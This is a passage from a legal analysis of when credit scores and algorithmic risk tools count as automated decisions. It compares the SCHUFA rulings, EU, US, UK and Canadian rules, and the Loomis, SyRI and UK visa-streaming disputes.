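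6. If the agency does shake it, Ana has to prove reliance with other evidence. She can ask the phone company for the data it holds on her, and she can call one of its employees as a witness. Many customers would give up at this point.

If she wins, the agency has to explain the score of 61. She doesn't get the phone contract or an explanation of scores that didn't lead to a refusal.

The agency could also argue that the refusal had no significant effect because the customer could use prepaid phone cards instead. OLG Nürnberg held that a refusal has no such effect if the customer can reasonably get the service in another way, and it rejected a complaint about a monthly rail pass because prepaid versions were available. The BGH treated decisive reliance as necessary for a significant effect, but that alone does not rule out the agency's argument. However, the CJEU's ruling on explanations arose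 from a contract that cost a third as much as Ana's.

### Which scores SCHUFA must explain, and how

Scores that no lender receives probably fall outside the right to an explanation. Each of the four claimants had also asked about a "base score", which was 20.22% in the case Pfitzer describes. SCHUFA says that it calculates this figure only to inform the person concerned. If that is true, no lender can have relied on it, and the BGH sees no right to have it explained. The Nuremberg and Munich judges had reached the same conclusion.

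The logic is sound, but the facts may be more complicated. According to LG Bayreuth, SCHUFA adjusts the base score up or down depending on the industry of the company requesting a score. If so, the base score helps determine the scores that lenders receive, and a full explanation of those scores would have to cover the base score too. OLG München added that a customer who shows such a score to a company herself has consented to its use. This is hard to accept in the case of someone looking for a flat in a city where every landlord asks for one.

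For scores that did lead to a refusal, the BGH held that SCHUFA's letter was inadequate. The letter rated types of data, such as past defaults, recent credit applications and length of credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". SCHUFA must explain how it reaches these ratings and how it weighs the types. It must also explain obvious inconsistencies, such as the tenfold range in its answers to one bank.

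Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining the weights would expose a protected algorithm. A more specific secrecy claim is still possible, subject to the weighing of interests that the CJEU required in CK's case.

The Bayreuth court had already ordered SCHUFA to give an explanation that leaves the formula secret. SCHUFA had to state what the score would have been without each item of data, grouping similar items that make a difference only together. Customers can learn from this which behaviour to avoid, but competitors could not use it to rebuild the model.

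The Dresden court must now hear all four cases again. It has to establish for each score whether an unfavourable decision followed and, if so, whether SCHUFA can shake the presumption. It also has to find out whether the base scores ever reached a lender. The claimants must reword two of their requests, because the BGH found it too vague to ask for the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" or for a score's "informative value".

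### Did SCHUFA win?

SCHUFA won all four appeals and, according to Hubrig, celebrated in a press release. It no longer has to explain its weighting to people whose scores did them no demonstrable harm, which the Dresden court would have required. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, therefore sees higher hurdles for consumers, whereas Pfitzer thinks the BGH made proof considerably easier for them. Both are right, since consumers face higher hurdles than under the Dresden ruling but can prove their case more easily than under the Nuremberg or Munich rulings. The comparison with Nuremberg and Munich matters more to a customer who has a refusal letter.

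Hubrig welcomes the presumption, which she calls the lightning-and-thunder rule because the refusal soon follows the score as thunder follows lightning. But she objects that a person who wants to know how SCHUFA weighs her data before applying for a loan has to wait until a lender turns her down. Hubrig thinks this reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards.

The objection is strong, particularly for people planning one large application, such as a mortgage, who can't risk a trial refusal. But they can still get some information. All four claimants had received their stored data, their recent scores and the ratings for each type of data before any court became involved. Without a refusal, they could not get an explanation of how the ratings arise and how much each counts.

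### The Austrian retailer

Austria's Administrative Court ruled on a related dispute on 11 June 2026 (gesetzefinden.at, 2026). In April 2019, a mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit rating in an agency's database. The company used such checks to decide whether customers could pay by instalments or on invoice. Its system could automatically refuse the chosen payment method if an agency sent a negative report or the company's own scoring produced too low a value. Like the German courts, the lower court started from the view that the duty to explain depends on whether Article 22 applies. The agency appealed.

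The lower court in Austria had a description of how the retailer decided, which German claimants usually lack. Austrian administrative courts also investigate the facts themselves, so less depends on what a customer can prove. But the court found only that the software could refuse automatically after a negative report, which leaves open whether it did so for this customer. The retailer could also get its information from an agency within its own corporate group. Under the BGH's presumption, the customer would not have to rule that source out. He would need to show only the external agency's score and a refusal soon afterwards, and the agency would then have to show that something else caused the refusal.

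### Section 37a and the new score

The German legislature has meanwhile tried to settle whether scoring is lawful. The CJEU had left open whether section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act authorised it, and LG Bayreuth held that it did not. A first attempt to replace section 31 with a new section 37a lapsed with the old parliament in 2025. Section 37a returned in the bill implementing the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, on which the Bundestag's legal affairs committee reported in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), and took effect on 20 November 2026.

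Its purpose is to create legal certainty after the SCHUFA judgment. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but thought that the draft of February 2026 missed it, and criticised the lack of exceptions to the ban on using address data. This ban may affect few scores. The chief executive of the agency in the Nuremberg case said that it judged people by their neighbourhood in about 0.4% of cases, when a mail-order company asked about somebody it did not know.

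If section 37a is a valid authorisation under Article 22, an agency can calculate scores lawfully even when lenders draw strongly on them. Proof of reliance would still be necessary, because the BGH held that the right to an explanation under the GDPR does not depend on whether the automated decision was lawful. Ana would therefore still have to show a score and a refusal. The GDPR also gives her no right to learn how reliable the scoring model is, and Pfitzer points to a new rule that applies here.

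SCHUFA, which holds data on more than 68 million people, also introduced a new scoring method on 17 March 2026. Huertas, in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, calls it one of the most significant changes to German consumer scoring in recent years. SCHUFA presents the new score, which uses twelve criteria, as more transparent. A customer who can follow the calculation has less need for a court to explain it, but she still can't see how the phone company used the score.

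The changeover may still produce unusually good evidence. The consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient". One could see no negative change in his finances, and another had more than €300,000 readily available. Complaints can't show how common such drops were. But if a company accepted a customer in February and refused her in April, and only her score had changed while her income and debts stayed the same, her case would come close to the comparison that defines reliance. She would have better evidence than any of the claimants in the German cases, provided the company had not changed its own rules in between.

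## Where do different laws draw the line between informing a decision and making it?

The EU Court of Justice set a demanding test, under which a lender must "draw strongly" on a score before the customer gains rights. German customers therefore have to litigate over how heavily the lender relied on it. Legislators have set different thresholds in other laws, some of which give people rights as soon as software takes part in a decision, and others only when no person plays a meaningful part in it.

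We can compare these laws by applying them to one lender. It receives 1,000 loan applications and buys a score for each applicant from a credit reference agency. Its guidelines recommend refusing anyone who scores below 65, which is 300 people. A loan officer makes every final decision and departs from the recommendation in 30 cases (3%), lending to 24 people who scored below 65 and refusing six who scored 65 or higher. Of the officer's 282 refusals, 276 match the recommendation, including the refusal of Ana, who scored 61.

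### Laws that apply to almost any use of a score

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) sets the lowest threshold for protection. It has applied since 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*. Article 18(8) covers every case in which a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The applicant can demand human intervention even if the processing was not decisive and the lender approved the loan. This includes an explanation, a chance to give her own view, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. A lender that refuses her must also tell her that it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

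This closes two gaps that the SCHUFA judgment left open. The explanation comes from the lender, which knows its own cut-off, and *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) emphasises that it must cover the effects of the processing on the decision. The review also covers the loan itself, so Ana could get the loan rather than a new score. She doesn't have to prove that the score determined the lender's decision.

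The rights may still achieve little, because the lender reviews its own decision and can refuse Ana again. Izquierdo Grau (2024), in *Los derechos del consumidor en los procesos de evaluación de solvencia*, doubts that the safeguards will have much effect. Górski worries that lenders will comply only formally, with technical explanations that customers can't use. Ana might learn from a list of factors and weights that her missed payments lowered her score by nine points, but not why a lender is entitled to refuse her for them. Górski therefore reads the right as also covering a legal justification, which lenders are unlikely to offer unless a court orders it.

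The Directive also covers only credit. An ordinary phone contract, which the customer pays for monthly as she uses the service, is not a credit agreement, so Ana would still need the German presumption about timing to get her score explained.

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act sets a slightly higher threshold. A lender must notify an applicant when it refuses credit or takes another adverse action "based in whole or in part on" information in a consumer report, which can be a credit reference agency's file or its score. Every notice must include the score, the main factors that lowered it, the agency's name, and a statement that the agency did not make the decision. SCHUFA used much the same statement to avoid explaining itself.

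In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an adverse action is "based on" a report only if the report was a necessary condition of it. The insurer GEICO had looked at Ajene Edo's credit score and then offered him the same rate he would have received with a neutral score, so the Court held that GEICO owed him no notice. This test resembles the comparison that defines reliance, but it leaves open which other score to use. Edo would have paid less with an excellent score, so his rate did depend on his score by that comparison, but the Court chose the neutral score as its baseline.

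On this reading, the lender owes the notice to those of its 282 refused applicants whom it would have accepted without the agency's information. Someone whose income was too low at any score would not strictly need one. Identifying who is owed a notice would take more effort than sending every refused applicant the same letter, so a low trigger can work well even where it is hard to tell whether the agency's information caused the refusal. But the letter gives Ana no right to have anyone reconsider her application. A separate statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles her to the main reasons for a refusal whether software or a person decided, and the lender can't satisfy it by writing that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

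### Material influence in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include systems intended to "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those used to detect financial fraud. Górski notes that the EU treats credit-scoring systems as high-risk because they determine people's access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity.

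Article 6(3) contains an exemption that depends on reliance. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The preamble explains material influence as an impact on the substance of a decision, and thereby on its outcome. To qualify, the system must also be intended for at least one of four limited roles:

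- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment

The agency that scores Ana can't rely on the last of these, even though lenders often describe a credit score as preparation for the officer's decision. Under the final sentence of Article 6(3), a listed system is "always" high-risk if it profiles people. Scoring Ana's likelihood of repaying is profiling by definition, however little weight lenders give the score. The exemption is more useful to the maker of a tool that only sorts uploaded payslips into the right folders.

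The profiling rule makes the Act much easier to apply than the SCHUFA test, because the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the agency knows before it makes a sale. The drawback is that a score nobody looks at carries the same duties as one that decides every application. Those duties mostly concern the system's quality, documentation and human oversight. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III. The Act also covers only AI systems, which excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people.

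Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a company takes a significant decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. Górski concludes that it doesn't cover credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. That reasoning doesn't apply to Ana's phone contract. Once the high-risk rules apply, she might have a claim to an explanation from the phone company itself, which the German courts have not given her.

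### Colorado's attempt to define influence

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, but the law never took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers decisions on lending, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

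Colorado's new law applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, it must actually affect the outcome. The 2024 law required a "substantial factor", but a system met that test if it assisted a decision and could alter it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*.

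In August 2026 the state attorney general's office put two standards for when a factor is de minimis to the public in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", and it doesn't qualify just because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, a score may be de minimis if other information played "a significantly larger role".

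Suppose a loan officer awards up to 70 points for income and up to 30 for a credit score, and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant gets 45 for income and 10 for her credit score, five short of the total she needs. Income contributed more to her total, but a credit score worth 25 points would have got her the loan. Standard 1 plainly covers her, while under Standard 2 the lender could argue that her score was de minimis. The office adopted Standard 2 in its interim draft of 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce. Final rules are due before the law takes effect.

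Under both standards, the office would presume material influence if the output concerned the person and was "consistent with the outcome", and the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen data. For the lender with 282 refusals, this presumption covers the 276 that match the recommendation, but not the six in which the officer refused people despite good scores.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation", since it applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. An accurate tool will often agree with good reviewers, so lenders that buy better tools will trigger the presumption more often. The objection is correct, but the lender can rebut the presumption and holds the records needed to do so. Germany's Federal Court of Justice justified its presumption about timing in a similar way. This argument for the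 presumption is weaker in Colorado, where only the attorney general can enforce the law, because the attorney general has the powers of a public authority and a refused customer does not. Still, a default rule helps a lender decide which refused applicants should receive a notice.

The rules on rebuttal are more troubling. Standard 1 let a company show that it had based its decision on another documented and consistently applied factor, "such as a GPA cut-off", and the lenders' trade group AFSA (2026) wanted similar treatment under Standard 2. AFSA wrote that the "independent factor" that governs an outcome in automated lending is often a firm rule, such as one on bankruptcy or a minimum credit score. A bankruptcy rule can be independent of the score, but a minimum score can't, because it uses the score to determine the outcome.

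Crenshaw reports that "consistently applied hard cut-offs" are grounds for rebuttal under the interim draft. If the final rules don't exclude cut-offs on the system's own output, a bank whose software refuses everyone who scores below 65 could use that consistency as evidence that the score had no material influence, even though the bank relied on it entirely. Crenshaw also asks the office to exempt tools that apply preset thresholds, arguing that they exercise no discretion. That is a reason to cover them, because no person would be reviewing the case who could notice that Ana was in hospital.

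A covered applicant who is refused must receive, within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the system's part in it. She can then ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She can also ask for false data to be corrected, but not the score itself. Lenders that already send federal credit notices can add the required information to them.

### California and the United Kingdom

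California's rules on automated decision-making technology apply to fewer processes than Colorado's law, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California covers only technology that replaces or would "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027, the day Colorado's law starts.

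CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, cited California's test when it urged Colorado to raise its own threshold. Colorado's threshold is lower, and the two tests also examine different things. California's depends on what the officer does, while Colorado's depends on how the score affects the outcome. California's rules do not cover a process in which an officer spends half an hour studying each applicant's payslips and score, even if the officer then refuses most applicants because of their scores. ZwillGen notes that human review does not automatically exempt a system in Colorado, though a company whose staff judge every file independently could argue that the system has no material influence.

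When California's rules apply, the business must give notice before it uses the technology and explain the result on request. It must also generally let people opt out or appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. The rules cover lending, but few ordinary borrowers may benefit, because the privacy statute behind the rules exempts personal information that banks handle under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, including much of a consumer's loan file.

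In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, and ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count.

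The reference to profiling makes reliance relevant again. Having little besides the score to go on counts against an officer's involvement being meaningful, even if the officer has full authority to depart from the score. California's test has no equivalent factor. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU delivered it after the UK had left the EU. A British agency therefore can't be sure whether its scores count as decisions when lenders draw strongly on them.

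The Act also lets British lenders refuse applicants by software alone without relying on one of the old exceptions, though strict conditions still apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. The lender must tell applicants about the decision and let them put their case, have a person intervene and contest the result. Applicants in the EU now have similar rights under the Consumer Credit Directive, even when a loan officer has carefully examined the file.

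### The proposal to amend Article 22

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would bring EU law somewhat closer to the British approach. The proposal keeps the phrase "based solely on automated processing", so the threshold would not change and the CJEU's interpretation of it would presumably still apply. The amendment would change how easily a lender can justify a decision that meets the threshold.

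The change concerns the exception for decisions necessary for a contract. On a strict reading, an automated decision isn't necessary if a bank officer could have made it instead. The Commission's wording would apply the exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". A bank could then refuse Ana automatically without her consent or a special law, although she would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

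This would considerably weaken the prohibition in consumer lending, where nearly every decision concerns a contract. Banks would also have less reason to employ an officer who clicks "refuse" after ten seconds, since they would no longer need one to make the process lawful. How much applicants would lose depends on how many of those officers ever changed a decision. The existing Article 22 remains in force until the European Parliament and the national governments agree on a text.

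### Canada's graded assessment

Canada's federal government sets the role that a person must play according to how serious the decision is. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The Directive binds federal departments but not private banks. It covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers", so a department can't avoid it by leaving the last step to an officer.

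Before using such a system, officials complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that gives points for risk. In one question, they choose between partial automation, where the system supports an officer with assessments or recommendations, and full automation, where it makes the decision. Full automation gets more points. Other questions cover whether the decision calls for discretion, how vulnerable the people affected are, how long the effects last and how easily the department can reverse them.

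The department's total, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level:

| Level | Share of maximum points | Typical effects | Human role required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Minor, brief and reversible | None in individual decisions |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | None in individual decisions |
| III | 51–75% | Serious, lasting and hard to reverse | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
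| IV | 76–100% | Very serious and irreversible | As for Level III |

Canada's design has the advantage of treating reliance on automated scores as one risk factor among many. Adding a qualified officer only lowers the points total, whereas under California's rules it takes the whole process outside the regulations. A Canadian department can let software decide minor permits, but not cases with irreversible effects.

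The levels still create sharp cutoffs. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, such as testing its data and consulting outsiders, gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system at 55% would drop from Level III to Level II, and the department would no longer need a person to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards prevent errors, but testing data doesn't give an applicant anyone to talk to. Officials also score their own projects, though they have to publish the results. At Levels III and IV, an officer who approves nearly everything the system recommends still formally makes the final decision.

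### The same lender under every test

The table shows how different laws would treat the lender with 1,000 applications. For Canada, the example is a hypothetical federal department that runs the same process for small loans.

| Law and start date | Operative words | Result for this lender | What the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, 20 November 2026 | "involves the use of automated processing" | Covers all 1,000 applications | Explanation, chance to respond and review, on request |
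| US Fair Credit Reporting Act, in force | "based in whole or in part on" | Covers those of the 282 refusals that depended on the agency's information | Notice with the score and main factors |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 | "materially influencing", but "always" high-risk if profiling | Covers the scoring system, whatever the officer does | Mainly indirect protection, through duties on the agency and lender |
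| Colorado SB 26-189, 1 January 2027 | "materially influence" | Presumption covers 276 refusals, and the lender can rebut it | Notice of the score's role, and human review where commercially reasonable |
| GDPR Article 22, in force | "based solely on automated processing" | Covers the lender if review is token, and the agency if the lender draws strongly on the score | Prohibition with exceptions, plus human intervention |
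| California rules, 1 January 2027 | "substantially replace" | Outside if the officer understands and analyses each file and can change the result | If covered, notice, access, and an opt-out or appeal |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, 5 February 2026 | "no meaningful human involvement" | Probably outside if the officer studies each file, inside if not | If covered, information, human intervention and a right to contest |
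| Canada's Directive, in force for federal departments | "assists or replaces" | Covered, probably at Level II | Published assessment, explanation and recourse |

The 3% figure doesn't determine the result under any of these laws. It shows that the officer is able to depart from a recommendation, which is one element of the tests in California and Colorado, but not how the officer handled the other 970 files. One officer might study all 1,000 applications and agree with the score in 970 of them. Another might accept the score in 970 without studying them and look only at the 30 from people who telephoned to complain. Both depart from the score in 3% of files, but the first officer's review probably keeps the lender outside the Californian and British rules, and the second's doesn't.

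The high triggers give the lender a reason to have an officer whose work looks like the first officer's on paper. The Consumer Credit Directive creates no such incentive, since Ana has the same rights whichever officer handled her file. Its drawback is that the lender must answer requests from people whose scores made no difference. That seems acceptable for an explanation or a second look, which only some applicants will request. It would be harder to accept if the same trigger led to a prohibition, because almost every lender uses automated processing somewhere.

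A law triggered by reliance on a score can also leave out people who need protection for another reason. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that withhold a prediction from the loan officer when the model is too uncertain about an applicant. The officer then decides unaided, so the decision doesn't rely on the score. But the applicant may wait longer and depends more on which officer she gets, and the model is more likely to be uncertain about people from groups with little lending history. Under Colorado's draft presumption, an output doesn't count if the officer never saw it and it wasn't used to screen data, even though the model's uncertainty determined how the lender handled her application.

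## What limits apply when judges and public authorities use risk scores?

Defendants can't choose another judge, and visa applicants can't get the same visa from another government, whereas a customer refused a loan can try another bank. Courts and public authorities also owe people duties that lenders don't, such as a fair hearing. Disputes in Wisconsin, The Hague and London concerned whether the use of risk scores breached those duties. In all three, the authorities said the score only assisted a human decision.

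### Eric Loomis's sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still take the other charges into account.

The judge ordered a pre-sentence report, which describes a defendant's background. It came with results from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool made by Northpointe. Such tools estimate how likely a defendant or prisoner is to reoffend or miss court. COMPAS uses the criminal file and an interview to score pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

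The report warned against using the scores to decide how harsh a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history (including his record under supervision), and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in confinement and five under supervision, out of a possible seventeen and a half years.

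Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the use of COMPAS had violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure, because he couldn't check the score's accuracy, because it described a group rather than him, and because it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

Northpointe treats the weights in its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not use them to check his scores' accuracy. The court replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. This reply is weak, because a badly chosen weight can distort a score as much as a wrong arrest count. The EU Court of Justice later gave CK a fuller right to an explanation than Loomis had,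 although CK's case concerned a €10 phone contract and Loomis faced six years in confinement.

The court took the second claim more seriously. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that letting such a score determine a sentence would raise a due process problem. But it thought a judge who weighs the score with other evidence has more complete information about the individual.

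As for sex, the court accepted that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both. Loomis had not brought a separate equal protection claim, and he had not proved that the judge relied on his sex.

### One factor among several

The court allowed judges to use a COMPAS score as a relevant factor when they divert low-risk offenders from prison, assess whether someone can be supervised safely in the community, or set the conditions of supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Even when deciding on community supervision, they must not treat the score as "the determinative factor". They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

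The rule on severity is fairly clear. A judge who adds two years to a sentence because of a score has broken it. The rule on imprisonment is much harder to apply, because the court allowed the score to inform a finding about whether Loomis could be supervised safely in the community, but not the decision to imprison him. The judge in La Crosse was choosing between probation and prison, so a finding that Loomis could not be supervised safely was also a reason to imprison him.

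Every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score must now list these limits. It should also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights and the calculation secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin
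- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing

The court expected these warnings to change as new research appeared. They give a judge reasons for caution but no guidance on how far to discount a score of eight out of ten.

### Can anyone check that a score was not decisive?

"Determinative" can mean that a factor is enough on its own or that it changes the outcome when added to other factors. Suppose a judge sends people to prison at eight points, and gives a defendant four for the offence, three for his record and two for a high risk score. The score adds the fewest points and could never lead to prison by itself, but without it he would have had seven points and avoided prison. The judge has therefore broken a rule against determinative scores only if the word has its second meaning. Real judges don't publish points, so an appeal court sees only a list of reasons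 and can't tell which of them changed the outcome.

Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result in Loomis's case, tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it, which she defined as depending on it. If reliance means that a different score would have led to a different outcome, a judge who gives scores any weight will eventually rely on one. If scores never changed a sentence, there would be little reason to show them to judges. Roggensack's distinction makes more sense as a limit on how much weight judges may give a score.

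The Wisconsin Supreme Court majority concluded from the sentencing transcript and the judge's later statements that he had given the COMPAS scores "little or no weight". When Loomis challenged the sentence, the judge said it "would have been exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS, and that the scores had merely reinforced his view. Loomis's lawyer also acknowledged that he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had not mentioned COMPAS.

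The judge's answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because he gave it while defending his own sentence and could have been sincerely mistaken about his reasoning. He also compared a high score with no score. A judge who already leans towards prison may see a high score as confirmation, but might reconsider if the score were two out of ten. Loomis's sentence could therefore have been the same without COMPAS and different with a low score. The US Supreme Court faced a similar choice of baseline in *Safeco v. Burr*.

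The judge's other reasons were not fully independent of the score, because COMPAS draws largely on criminal history and the judge cited Loomis's history as a separate reason. The same arrests could count twice, once as his record and again through the score. If so, removing the score would change less than one might expect, but the judge's list of reasons would still overstate the evidence against Loomis.

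Justice Abrahamson, who also agreed with the result, wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the defendant. She noted that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, although in her view it "needed all the help it could get". Her proposal would give appeal courts more to review, and a judge might notice while explaining the tool that it was a poor fit. But the explanation wouldn't prove what the judge would have done with a different score.

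The burden of proof also worked against Loomis. In Wisconsin, a defendant must show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. A German customer who is refused soon after being scored now benefits from a presumption that the score was the reason. Loomis had no such presumption, even though the judge cited his score aloud while ruling out probation.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear his case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. Courts in other states have dealt with narrower questions. In *State v. Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals held that a defendant was entitled to see his full risk assessment, not just a summary, when the judge used it to set his probation conditions. The Wisconsin court had considered access to the questions and answers sufficient. The Kansas ruling goes further, but it doesn't settle how much weight a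 judge may give the score. In *State v. Gordon* (2018), Iowa's Supreme Court let a judge consider the risk scores in a pre-sentence report. It did not decide whether using them violated due process, because the defendant had not raised the point at sentencing.

### SyRI and the right to private life

A score can also affect someone before anybody makes a decision about them. The Dutch government's SyRI system searched for benefit and tax fraud by linking public bodies' files, which could cover up to 17 categories of data. One possible sign of fraud was a couple who had registered at different addresses but seemed to live together, since couples who live apart can claim more. Each sign earned points, rarer signs earned more, and cases that scored below a cut-off dropped out. Officials then checked the remaining cases for errors and chose which people to name in a risk report as worth investigating.

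A risk report could stay in a register for two years without the person's knowledge, and the police and prosecutors could ask about it. The law did not allow a penalty based solely on the report. Several civil society groups, led by the lawyers' organisation NJCM, argued that submitting a report was still an automated decision under Article 22. The state answered that officials had to investigate before any decision with legal consequences.

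The Hague District Court (2020) left that question open. It reviewed the legislation under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere only where this is necessary and proportionate. But it borrowed from Article 22 of the GDPR in holding that a risk report had a "similarly significant effect" on the person's private life, even if no investigation or penalty followed. It counted this effect when assessing how serious the interference was.

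The human check therefore mattered less than it might have under Article 22, where the state could argue that the officials' involvement took SyRI outside the rule altogether. Under Article 8, the check was only one safeguard for the court to weigh, and the court found it insufficient because outsiders could not see how officials made the final selection. The court also found that the report itself, and its storage and possible use, had a significant effect. In the SCHUFA case three years later, the EU Court of Justice found a significant effect only because lenders acted on the score.

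Secrecy weakened the state's case most. The government refused to reveal the risk model or its indicators because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection, so the judges could not verify its claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, or check whether the model was biased against poorer people and immigrants. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. In February 2020 the court ruled that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect because the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*).

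The court did not rule out fraud scores in general. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with private life, and it distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases in which authorities had used limited data and objective criteria to choose whom to inspect. The government didn't appeal and stopped using SyRI. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) conclude that a court might accept a similar system if the state were more open about it. They think ending SyRI was no great loss because it had apparently never uncovered much fraud.

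### How a visa rating changed the scrutiny

The visa streaming tool that the UK Home Office dropped in 2020 rated applications red, amber or green. A red rating meant the officer should spend more time on the file and justify any approval to a more senior colleague. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), about 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

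That gap does not prove that officers relied on the ratings. If the tool was good at spotting weak applications, red ones would have failed more often even if the officers had never seen the colours. The officers' workloads are stronger evidence. *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (Bolt, 2020) lists how many decisions a fully trained officer had to make in a day. For visit visas in Croydon, the number was 22.5 for red applications, 27 for amber and 54 for green. In a seven-and-a-half-hour day, that allows 20 minutes for a red application and just over eight for a green one. In Manila, officers had to decide 84.6 green applications a day, or about one every five minutes. A manager also had to validate any decision that went against the rating, so departing from it took extra work.

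Bolt, then the chief inspector of borders and immigration, was confident that officers didn't automatically refuse applications rated red. He was less sure that they judged every application rated green on its merits, because they had daily targets and approved nearly 100% of those applications. The clearest sign that officers relied on the ratings was therefore among people who got their visas. Those people had no reason to complain, but applicants with equally good applications rated red had to pass a harder test.

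The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a campaign group, challenged the tool with help from the legal organisation Foxglove. Their case was based on equality law, which treats nationality as part of race. The tool automatically gave a red rating to applicants from countries on a "suspect" list. A minister may authorise closer scrutiny of certain nationalities, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. The campaigners therefore had to argue that the ratings influenced decisions as well as scrutiny. They said a red rating encouraged confirmation bias, leading officers to give evidence against an applicant more weight than evidence in favour.

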